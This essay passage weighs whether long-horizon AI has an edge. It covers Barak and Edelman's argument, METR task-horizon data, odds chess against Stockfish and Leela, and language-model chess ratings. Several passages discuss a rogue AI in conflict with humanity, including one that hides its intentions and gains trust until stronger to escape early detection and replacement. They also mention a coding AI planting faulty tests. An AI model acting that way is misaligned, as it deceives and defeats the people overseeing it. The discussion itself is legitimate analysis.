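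They call a goal short-term if it produces something that people can judge on its own, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. Increasing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

They expect long-term AIs to have little advantage mainly because skill helps less as plans get longer. They illustrate this with a rough graph of how predictable events are at different distances into the future, and how much ability the best possible prediction requires. Events in the near future are fairly predictable. Further ahead, uncertainty grows, and good predictions need more skill, data and computing power. Beyond some horizon, events are so unpredictable that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for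 example, complex models are much better than simple ones for the next few days, but a forecast for a distant date can only give the average for the season.

More skill extends the forecast horizon slowly in a chaotic system because errors grow exponentially. For example, if any error in measuring the present doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once the error has grown about 1,000 times, then the forecast is good for 20 days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate adds only another 20 days. Barak and Edelman think that small differences in the present have similarly large effects in economies and societies, though they don't claim that these meet the formal definition of chaos.

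They also offer evidence from human careers. The Swedish army tested the cognitive ability of recruits, and Dal Bó and colleagues later compared men's scores across occupations. Barak and Edelman reproduce the averages:

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
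| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Chief executives of large companies earn about three times as much as doctors but score lower on average. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. The average chief executive of a large company is only in about the top 20%.

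The same table partly supports the opposite view, since average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. Whatever the tests measure seems to correlate with getting the more demanding of these jobs. Companies also choose leaders for experience, connections and ambition, which can lower the average score even if intelligence helps. The scores are also relative to other people, so they are weak evidence about an AI that differs from every chief executive by much more than chief executives differ from doctors.

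### The chief executive and the adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. An AI adviser might simulate the effects of a decision and explain its advice in terms of something people can measure, for example that selling a product at a loss would increase market share. The chief executive would then decide and check the result.

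An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that can't be explained in this way. The company would have to follow them blindly, perhaps for years, before it saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman compare this to a queen sacrifice whose only justification is a huge tree of moves. If the opponent has 30 replies at each turn, showing that the sacrifice wins within five further moves requires an answer to each of 30^5 (about 24 million) lines of play. They think that a company's surroundings are too unpredictable for such a strategy to work, and that sensible boards wouldn't trust one.

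Chess engines don't plan whole games, since they search again after every reply. Deep Blue could beat strong players over 40 moves without predicting the fortieth, because it was better at judging the positions its search reached. The driver in Yudkowsky's example also gets to the airport without predicting the traffic lights. Unpredictability does limit plans fixed in advance, but an agent that keeps adjusting its plan can reach a distant goal despite events it didn't foresee.

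This reply weakens the argument from chaos, but it also strengthens the case for the human adviser's client. If progress towards a distant goal consists of many short steps, and people can check each step against a measure such as market share, a human leader with good AI tools can take the same steps as an AI chief executive. The AI would keep an advantage if it could act much faster, or judge which steps were promising in ways that people couldn't check.

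Barak and Edelman consider the second possibility, an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling", and see no evidence for it in deep learning's successes. Chess networks are at least partial evidence, since the transformer that DeepMind trained on Stockfish's scores plays at grandmaster level against people without searching or explaining anything. Players can trust such a program because they know the results of many of its games. A company that follows a ten-year strategy gets one result every ten years, so it would have much less reason to trust an AI's intuition, even if the intuition were excellent.

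### How training favours short tasks

Barak and Edelman also argue that developers will find it easier to train AI on short tasks than on long ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, a mistake along the way can prevent the system from getting it. A system with a 1% risk of a fatal mistake at each step would complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps. Chess is unusually well suited to training on long tasks, because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else.

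Barak and Edelman expect a system trained on short tasks to pursue short-term goals. Their example is an AI that writes software and gets a reward when its code passes a test. Later, it also writes the tests. They see no grounds for worrying that it would deliberately fail one task to plant a faulty test that made all its future tasks easy, because the training rewarded success on each task separately and never rewarded a sacrifice for later tasks. They concede in a footnote that a system trained in short episodes could still end up with long-term goals by accident, though they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI designed to have such goals.

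Two readers of the essay made objections that don't depend on how AI develops. One wrote that an AI needs only one long plan that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. The other questioned their division of jobs into long-term and short-term. Scientists can pursue a programme for decades, as when Grigori Perelman completed a proof of the Poincaré conjecture along lines that Richard Hamilton had sketched long before, while many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter. If the second reader is right, the Swedish scores don't separate long-term from short-term thinking.

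### Human partners in chess and in AI research

Human-engine chess teams provide the closest test of whether people keep adding value to their machines. In "advanced chess" tournaments, players consult engines during the game. Barak and Edelman write that in the 1990s and 2000s such teams consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, and presume that the human player would now be superfluous.

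A lack of tournaments is weak evidence, because organisers may have lost interest. Fortresses suggest that a human partner could still sometimes correct an engine. But Tsvetkov expected that teaching Stockfish to recognise fortresses would gain no Elo at all, so a partner who was right about fortresses but contributed nothing else would probably not change the results either.

This is consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument, since winning a game of chess is a short-term goal by their definition, and they expect machines to dominate at those. But it shows that "humans aided by AI" can become a poor description of one side. If the people contribute almost nothing, the contest is effectively between two AIs, and it matters much more whether the AI with short-term goals is as strong as the other.

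So far, people have kept an important role in AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance. METR called the estimate very uncertain. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through AI helping people, rather than working fully autonomously.

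Barak has since moved to OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* mentions, and OpenAI has published similar findings. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. The staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one wasn't at all sure this would last.

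### How long a task AI can finish

Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Barak and Edelman's claim that the method had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings is therefore out of date. Their explanation of its limits has held up better, because computers can check answers in coding and mathematics, and the method remains hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

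The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model should complete half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance on a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

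In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated this work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

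That is about a tenfold increase per year. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. The reported doubling time does not yet show a slowdown.

Results from everyday work are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing code for running finished models (25%).

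The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Part of the difference is that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, and that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check.

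Task length may also be the wrong measure for testing Barak and Edelman's argument. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a short task whose answer no computer can check. These failures fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will do best where people can grade the work, but they suggest that judgement and planning far ahead are separate difficulties.

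A working week is still much shorter than a strategy that lasts years. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, and at METR's latest rate of growth AI would go from week-long to year-long tasks in about 20 months. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent can finish many of them much faster. It can also find out at once whether its program runs, while a company has to wait ten years to test a ten-year strategy, however quickly its AI works.

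## Games in which the engine starts a piece down

A strong engine will reliably beat an ordinary player if both start with the same pieces. To make a game between unequal players more even, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting without some pieces. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger side starts without a queen. Odds games can test the claim, important in arguments about AI, that enough intelligence beats any advantage in resources.

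Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. According to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In 2023, titotal tested this claim by playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces missing.

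### An extra queen against Stockfish

From his online ratings, titotal estimated his official rating at about 1100, and he put Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about one point per 1.3 million games. He played Lichess's strongest computer level, which was set to a search depth of 22 and one second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish | Points missing | titotal's results |
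|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 10 games, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | 5 | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | Lost every game (a few) |

At queen odds, he avoided risky tactics and traded pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, a 50% lead, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for tactics. He also won easily at queen odds when he gave Stockfish more time and a deeper search.

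A missing rook was much harder to exploit than two missing bishops, although the traditional values differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and the engine had usually won back most of the material before he could use the extra rook.

He concluded that some advantages in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might have the world's armies against it while it still depended on people for electricity and computers. A weaker AI under human control might also defeat a more intelligent rogue one. But he said the experiment showed very little about how large the advantage would have to be. He thought it would take far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while badly outnumbered, and secrets, new technology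 and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

An extra piece also helps weak players less than strong ones. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player near the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Kaufman thought a player rated 1400 could probably give a knight to one rated 1100, which makes the knight worth about 300 points at titotal's level.

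The results against Stockfish don't fit this scale. An even score with two extra bishops means the bishops made up for a gap of about 2,450 points. Kaufman's estimates come from games between people, so one possible explanation is that Stockfish plays much less skilfully when giving odds than a person of comparable strength would.

### Sound moves and traps

Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps for weak players. To see what this costs, suppose an engine that is a rook down has two moves. The sound move trades queens and leaves it five pawns behind. The other move offers a bishop as bait. If the opponent takes it, the engine wins the opponent's queen and is three pawns ahead, but a quiet reply avoids the trap and leaves the engine eight pawns behind. Minimax gives

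max( −5, min(−8, +3) ) = max(−5, −8) = −5

and the engine trades queens. The +3 makes no difference, however likely the opponent is to take the bishop.

Now suppose that the opponent is an amateur who would take the bishop 40% of the time. The engine has a 4% chance of winning after the queen trade, 1% if the trap fails and 80% if it works:

Queen trade: 0.04
Trap: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.33

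Choosing moves by how this opponent is likely to err is called opponent modelling, and here it makes a win about eight times as likely. If q is the chance that the opponent takes the bishop, the trap is the better choice when

0.01(1 − q) + 0.80q > 0.04

which is true for any q above about 4%. In an even position, the sound move might give the engine a 50% chance, while the trap gives 20% if it fails and 95% if it works. The opponent would then have to fall for it more than 40% of the time. Assuming perfect replies therefore costs an engine little in an ordinary game but a great deal when it starts a queen down.

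Unlimited computing power would not fix this. If a side without its queen is lost, as nearly everyone assumes, Shannon's exhaustive search would score every move for that side −1, so it would not rank a clever trap above giving away another piece. Beating a particular person from a lost position also requires a model of that person.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the risk of playing for mistakes. If you choose among the three options at random with equal probability, nobody can exploit you, but you can't exploit anyone either. Always playing paper beats someone who always plays rock, but it loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. An engine that sets traps likewise does worse against an opponent who sees through them, though it has little to lose when it is already a queen down.

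Minimax also leaves out what players can learn from each other's moves. If your opponent's move looks bad, you may have missed a tactic, and if it is better than you expected, you may have underestimated them. It makes sense to seek complications when you are behind, play safely when you are ahead, even if your lead shrinks, and look for weaknesses in your opponent's style. A player who could search every line to the end wouldn't need these habits to hold a won position, but no real player can.

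How suspicious you should be also depends on your opponent's other options. If a strong opponent offers you a queen for no obvious reason, it is probably a trap if they have several other good moves, but it may be desperation if they are already losing. This reasoning is hard to turn into an algorithm because it makes the value of a position depend on the choices that led to it as well as on what can follow. You can start from positions that are clear whatever the opponent intended, such as one with checkmate on the next move, and work outwards from those. Trading pieces similarly helped titotal by leading to simple positions that he could judge for himself.

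### Teaching Leela to give odds

Leela's developers first tried a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts this version at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale at queen odds. Since titotal had a Lichess rapid rating of 1600, the Elo formula would give him an expected score of about 24% against it, compared with his 90% against Stockfish. This suggests that contempt helped a lot even without special training, though the comparison isn't controlled, because Leela and Stockfish differ in many other ways.

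After about a year, volunteers began training networks specifically for odds games, which *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes as much stronger than contempt alone. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the training games were played at knight odds between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. The new version then played 18 unofficial games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds per move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result against grandmasters at these odds was three wins, eight draws and ten losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon.

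The search still had a strange fault, which Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Beyond a certain point, Leela did worse when it examined more positions. Joshi compared the ordinary search with a new one:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

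Leela ordinarily uses AlphaZero's search, which gets closer to minimax the longer it runs. A short search still allows for some mistakes by the opponent, but a long one finds the refutations of Leela's traps, so Leela stops setting them. The extra search makes Leela's predictions more accurate for a perfect opponent but less accurate for its actual opponent.

Search-contempt stops improving the opponent's play after a set number of tries. Suppose that, in the example above, the search has spent four of its first ten tries on the reply that takes the bishop. From then on, it keeps choosing that reply 40% of the time while still improving the engine's own moves. An ordinary search would shift nearly all its tries to the quiet reply and then reject the trap. Search-contempt models opponents crudely, only as people who often play moves that look good at first, but Joshi reports that it added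 about 150 Elo points against people online.

Readers of titotal's experiment proposed two reasons for Stockfish's poor results: it had little practice at starting without a queen, and it was trying to play perfectly rather than exploit mistakes. In a later review of the experiment on the page of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader thought Leela's progress didn't show which mattered more, since training on odds games helps with both. Joshi's results are better evidence for the second reason, because they come from changing the search. A lack of practice alone would not easily explain why a longer search made the ordinary version worse and the new one better.

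### Results against masters and grandmasters

In March 2025, after the search upgrade, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a person would need to break even with Leela at five minutes per side plus three seconds per move. With Leela playing White, his estimates were 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was rated 3131, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match at knight odds. Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier the best engine was about even with ordinary grandmasters at knight odds in blitz, and people would have considered queen odds a joke.

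Estimates like these rely largely on games that anyone can start online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which plots results for many handicaps, gives reasons why such games may overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a larger handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Leela moves quickly, and people may copy its pace and play worse than usual. A reader adds that people may also resign too early, because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.

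Leela has also done well in arranged matches. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The first, at queen odds and bullet speed (even faster than blitz), was a draw. Leela then won two blitz matches, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had White, and so the advantage of moving first, in eight of the 14 rook-odds games.

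People do better with more time. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played a match against Leela at knight odds with a classical time limit, the slow kind used in serious tournaments. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a message from Kaufman reporting that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to play.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a larger test on 29 November 2025. Players at a Jerusalem chess club had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. It scored 22 out of 31, or 0.71 per game, which is equivalent to a lead of about 155 rating points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321.

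This figure could be too high or too low. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving young players are often stronger than their ratings, so Leela may have done better than 2321 suggests. It also moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It plays as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw, even against players it might have beaten. With only 31 games, a few different results would change the rating noticeably.

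Everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents missed something, and the players who won simplified into endings where the extra material was decisive.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an even match at classical speed would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds or 2600 at knight odds. In blitz at rook odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. The gap between people's classical and blitz play is normally estimated at about 500 points, so thinking time seems to matter even more in odds games. The project also estimates that, at the start of a game, a missing rook matters about four times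 as much as a missing pawn, and a missing knight about three times as much. This helps explain why titotal found rook odds so much harder than odds of two bishops.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes per side, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing on his first day. The next best score was 25 to 32.

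Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponent couldn't make progress without giving material back. Participants found draws fairly easy, but draws didn't help them win the prize. The Leela Chess Zero team expects the bot's results to get worse with every extra minute or second that people have to think.

### How much a missing queen costs

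Some people have used chess engines to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. In one version of the argument, AlphaZero is rated about 3500 and a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, or 2,000 points, AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1500 when it starts without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it.

The same calculation gives Stockfish a rating of about 1550 at queen odds, so it should have scored 93% against titotal, but it lost about 90% of the games. For Leela, the figure of 1500 is much too low, at least in blitz. Kaufman's March 2025 estimates put the break-even point for queen odds between 2300 and 2400, the usual official ratings for the two titles below grandmaster. So the calculation overestimated Stockfish, which assumes perfect replies, and underestimated Leela, which plays for mistakes.

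The conclusion that a grandmaster would beat an engine without a queen probably still holds in classical chess, where players have plenty of time. Nobody seems to have run a large classical test at queen odds, but if Leela's rating falls by 600 points from blitz to classical, as it seems to at rook odds, it would be about 1750. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then have an expected score of about 0.99.

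Assigning a fixed value to each pawn doesn't work, because the value of material depends on how well the weaker side uses it, how well the stronger side sets problems, and how much time they have. The calculation also takes AlphaZero's rating from games that began with equal pieces, mostly against other engines, and that rating doesn't measure how good AlphaZero is at confusing people.

Leela's odds games are a counterexample to the wider argument that a superhuman AI might do much the same things as people, only better. That argument rests partly on AlphaZero's style. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, most of its moves make sense to experts, and it lost some games. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela avoids trades even when this makes its position worse, and steers for pawn structures that people have rarely played. An engine's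 play may look familiar because familiar moves are good in equal positions, but an engine that starts far behind has more to gain from positions that people don't understand.

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on chess. An AI can't create energy from nothing, however intelligent it is, and it would probably need experiments to design a working fusion plant. These limits apply to people too, so they don't show who would win a conflict.

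### What odds games say about conflict with an AI

People can still beat Leela when its handicap is large enough. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess reports playing Leela without its two bishops and two knights (12 points of material) and getting a win after about nine games and 40 minutes. Leela had so few pieces left that the player could check its possible moves one by one for danger. Removing pieces also leaves the engine fewer options to search, so its skill helps it less.

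This result supports titotal's objection to Miles. A single kind of contest in which the less intelligent side wins is enough to prove that being less intelligent than your opponent doesn't by itself mean you will lose. But the experiment is weak evidence of how large an advantage that side needs, because it tested Stockfish, which wasn't designed for odds games, and volunteers soon built a program that was far better at them. One reviewer on the page of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* considers the main result "severely undermined". When a capable system loses at a handicap, this shows only that the handicap was enough to beat that system, used in that way.

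Some readers thought the handicap at which an amateur beats Stockfish has no bearing on what people would need to beat an AI in a real conflict, because chess lacks too much of what would matter there. One reply is that if Stockfish had kept winning with hardly any pieces, that would have been a reason to worry more about AI, so its failure to do so should be some reason to worry less. This is fair, but the result is weaker evidence now that we know how badly Stockfish plays these games.

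In an odds game, both players can see the handicap from the start. But an AI with few resources would have good reason to wait, cooperate and gain people's trust until it was stronger. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that titotal's scenario depends on people discovering the AI early, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. People may therefore lose their advantage before they can use it. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its makers might inspect it, change it or replace it with a newer system.

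Outside chess, resources can also grow and change sides. A chess engine gains material only by promoting a pawn, whereas an AI could earn money, obtain more computers or persuade some people to help it against others. People can form alliances too, and change the rules they live by. If an AI flooded an economy with forged banknotes, for example, a government could issue new notes. Listing ways a cleverer opponent could exploit human institutions is easier than estimating how quickly those institutions would adapt.

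Leela also has to wait for its opponent to move. In a conflict without turns, a fast AI could act many times before people responded. This would resemble blitz more than classical chess, and Leela did much better against people in blitz than in slower games with the same piece missing. The AI would have less of an advantage wherever it depended on slow physical processes, such as building a factory.

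Practice helped both Leela and the people who beat it. Leela learned to exploit mistakes by playing a large number of training games against an imitation of human players. No AI could rehearse a conflict with humanity in the same way, though it might still learn a lot about people's mistakes from records of their behavior. Among the people who beat Leela, Xiong lost on his first day, and a player with a blitz rating of about 2470 needed some 70 games at queen odds to score above 50%. In a conflict that happened only once, neither side could learn from losing.

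Noughts and crosses is so small that a careful child can draw against any opponent, even AIXI, if the opponent can only make legal moves. Chess gives a cleverer player more room to use that advantage, and the world offers far more possible actions than chess. This suggests that chess could understate what intelligence can do, and some people infer that a modest advantage in intelligence would be decisive in the world. But many of the world's extra possibilities are unpredictable, and Barak and Edelman's argument about long plans applies to those.

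Strategy video games would be a better test than chess, since players can hide their forces and build new ones during the game. Another reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that people often beat the computer in such games even when the designers give it extra resources. In those matches, the people are the more intelligent side but have fewer resources. An experiment could reverse the roles by giving a small starting army to a strong AI trained against imitations of human players. It would show how far skill can make up for resources when both sides can hide and build forces, though the game would still limit what the AI could do.

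## Language models at chess and what skill at the game measures

Leela beat Nakamura 14–2 while starting without a knight, but it can only play chess. Many early AI researchers would not have expected a machine to play chess so well and do nothing else. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

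Kasparov also linked chess to intelligence in general, but drew the opposite prediction. In a 1989 interview, he said that no machine would ever beat him and that no program would surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination. He asked the interviewer to picture a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview. That October he won both games of a short match against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

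His prediction about himself held for eight years. Skill at chess turned out to be separable from general ability. Programs that could write a passable poem or interview someone on any subject came about 25 years after Deep Blue's win and used different methods.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called chess the fruit fly of AI, a comparison he credited to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap, they breed quickly, and much of what is true of their genes is also true of other animals' genes. After Deep Blue's win, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies. Developers competed on playing strength, which they could increase with faster hardware without learning how people find good moves while considering so few positions.

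### General models that lose to chess programs

Unlike Deep Blue, most language models play chess badly, but they can do some of what Kasparov thought no machine could. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models. At each move, the model starts a new conversation with no record of the game. It can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits the game if, on any move, it takes ten conversation turns without moving or gives three invalid answers.

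Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Only reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, scored above 50%. On average, reasoning models won 45% of their games and the other models won 0.7%. Models without reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions and only 3% by checkmate. GPT-4o followed the instructions but drew 27 of its 30 games, apparently because most reached the limit of 100 moves per side. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30.

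The best models then played Dragon 1, a version of the Komodo engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level is rated about 250 on Chess.com's scale, and each level above that adds about 125 points. Kolasani and colleagues gave each model the rating at which its expected total score under the Elo formula equals its actual total. For example, a model that scores 18 out of 30 against a level rated 625 and 12 out of 30 against one rated 750 gets a rating of 687.5.

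The highest rating was 758, slightly above the Chess.com average, which o3 reached at low effort. o3 may be able to play better than this, because it had done better against the random player at medium effort.

Occasional blunders are enough to keep a rating low. Another reasoning model, o4-mini at medium effort, blundered on 4.2% of its moves. If blunders are independent, it has an 18% chance of playing 40 moves without one.

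The results also depended on how the researchers presented the game. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73% against the random player in the standard test but 97% when it was given the board and legal moves and only had to choose a move. When the models couldn't get a list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini improved to 87%. With thirty games, some of the variation could be luck, but a test of chess skill shouldn't depend this much on how the game is presented.

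A language model can also get its chess skill from an engine. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, which plays at 2697 and explains its moves. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen contains a network from Leela rated 2987. This network processes the position, and a small language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

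### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A language model may choose a good move because it has seen the position in its training text. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from understanding with 1,500 positions of three kinds. Five hundred were familiar positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another 500 were reached by having each side make ten random moves. For the last 500, a program scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

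All the language models did worse as the positions became less familiar. Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Leela never suggested an illegal move.

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them shouldn't break them more often because a position looks strange. The count of illegal answers includes some that were not valid chess notation. These made up 14% of Claude's answers and almost half of all the answers counted as illegal. But the pattern also held when the researchers checked the moves in a second notation.

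The quality of the moves is harder to interpret because strange positions may be more difficult, and the study had no human players for comparison. The study measured how much each move worsened the position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 51 per move in familiar positions and about 850 in scattered ones. With moderate reasoning, it lost 12 in familiar positions and 299 in scattered ones.

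Pleiss and colleagues compare these improvements as percentages, 77% for familiar positions and 65% for scattered ones, because the starting levels were so different. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers, which seems too strong. Measured in hundredths of a pawn, the improvement was more than ten times as large in the scattered positions. Memory seems unlikely to explain that, because almost none of those positions could come up in a real game.

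The tests of Gemini and Claude used the least reasoning their settings allowed, so they show little about how those models play when they reason. An online leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates Gemini 3 Flash at 328 on its minimal reasoning setting and 1866 on medium. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400. A model can fall below that because it loses the game after two illegal attempts at the same move.

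### Ratings in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, the highest-rated language model on this leaderboard was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, with a rating of 2243. The leaderboard's estimated equivalent on the official international scale is about 2130, the level of a strong club player. The model had played only 13 games, and the 95% confidence interval was 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra had a more reliable rating of 1996 after 61 games, and o3 had a rating of 1334.

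The best language models now play better than most people who play chess, but they are still much weaker than engines. Stockfish doesn't appear on the leaderboard, but titotal assumed that its official rating would be about 3550. At that rating, a player rated 2130 could expect to score about one point in 3,500 games against it. This estimate is rough because the two ratings come from different groups of players.

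Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable either. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 on this leaderboard, but Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed it at 1869 on another in April. o3's ratings of 758 and 1334 likewise differ at least partly because the tests used different scales, reasoning effort and rules.

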